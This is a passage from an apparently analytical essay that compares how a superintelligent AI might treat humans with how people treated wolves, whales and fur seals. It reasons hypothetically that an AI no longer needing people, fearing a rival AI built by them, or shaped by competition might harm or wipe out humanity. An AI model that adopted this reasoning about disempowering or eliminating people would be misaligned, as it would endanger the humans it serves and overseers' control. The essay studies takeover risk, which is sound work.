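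Even selfish people have reasons to protect the species they depend on. AI depends on people for now, because they make its chips, run its power stations and repair its machines. If robots could do all of this, an AI might need people no more than a modern haulage company needs horses, and so might lose this selfish reason to protect them.

A superintelligence might have reason to fear people, because a species that had built one could build another, and the second might be a rival. Chimpanzees pose no such threat to humans. Wolves are a closer parallel, since people exterminated them across much of western Europe, largely to protect livestock. A superintelligence might be so far ahead that it had nothing to fear, but it would have to be sure of that before it left people free to build a rival.

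Abundance should make it easier for a more capable AI to treat people well. An AI with access to the energy and materials of space would need Earth much less than the farmers around the Virunga volcanoes need land. If its resources grew a thousandfold, the share it gave up by sparing Earth would fall by the same factor. The human record is only mildly encouraging here. Wealth makes kindness easier, and richer countries protect more land, but wealth also lets people satisfy new wants at animals' expense, and richer countries eat more meat.

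Competition could remove whatever weak concern an AI began with. If many AIs competed for resources, those that used none on people would grow slightly faster. This effect would be slow if the kinder AIs gave up very little. Suppose two AIs start out equal, and one gives up a millionth of its resources in every round of growth. It would take about 700,000 rounds to fall to half the size of its rival. If it gave up 1%, it would take only 69. Steady competition would therefore eliminate generous AIs long before barely kind ones, unless a few of the barely kind ones had to provide all the resources used on people.

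Superintelligences might also be better than humans at agreeing not to compete, but their agreements would not necessarily benefit weaker species. In 1911, four governments signed a treaty that ended their destructive competition for fur seals, but its purpose was to secure their supply of skins.

Humans have also never acted as one agent. Animals often had allies who gained nothing from harming them, such as voters with no cattle and governments with no whaling fleet. A single AI, or a million copies of it, might include no such dissenters, so it could be more consistently kind or ruthless than humanity has ever been.

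Some species survived partly because people were unable to kill them all. Whalers left a few hundred Antarctic blue whales, partly because the last ones were so hard to find. The survivors then had decades to breed while people's attitudes changed. A superintelligence would probably have no trouble finding the last few hundred humans. If it came to value people only after doing most of the damage, as humans did with whales, there might be nobody left to protect.
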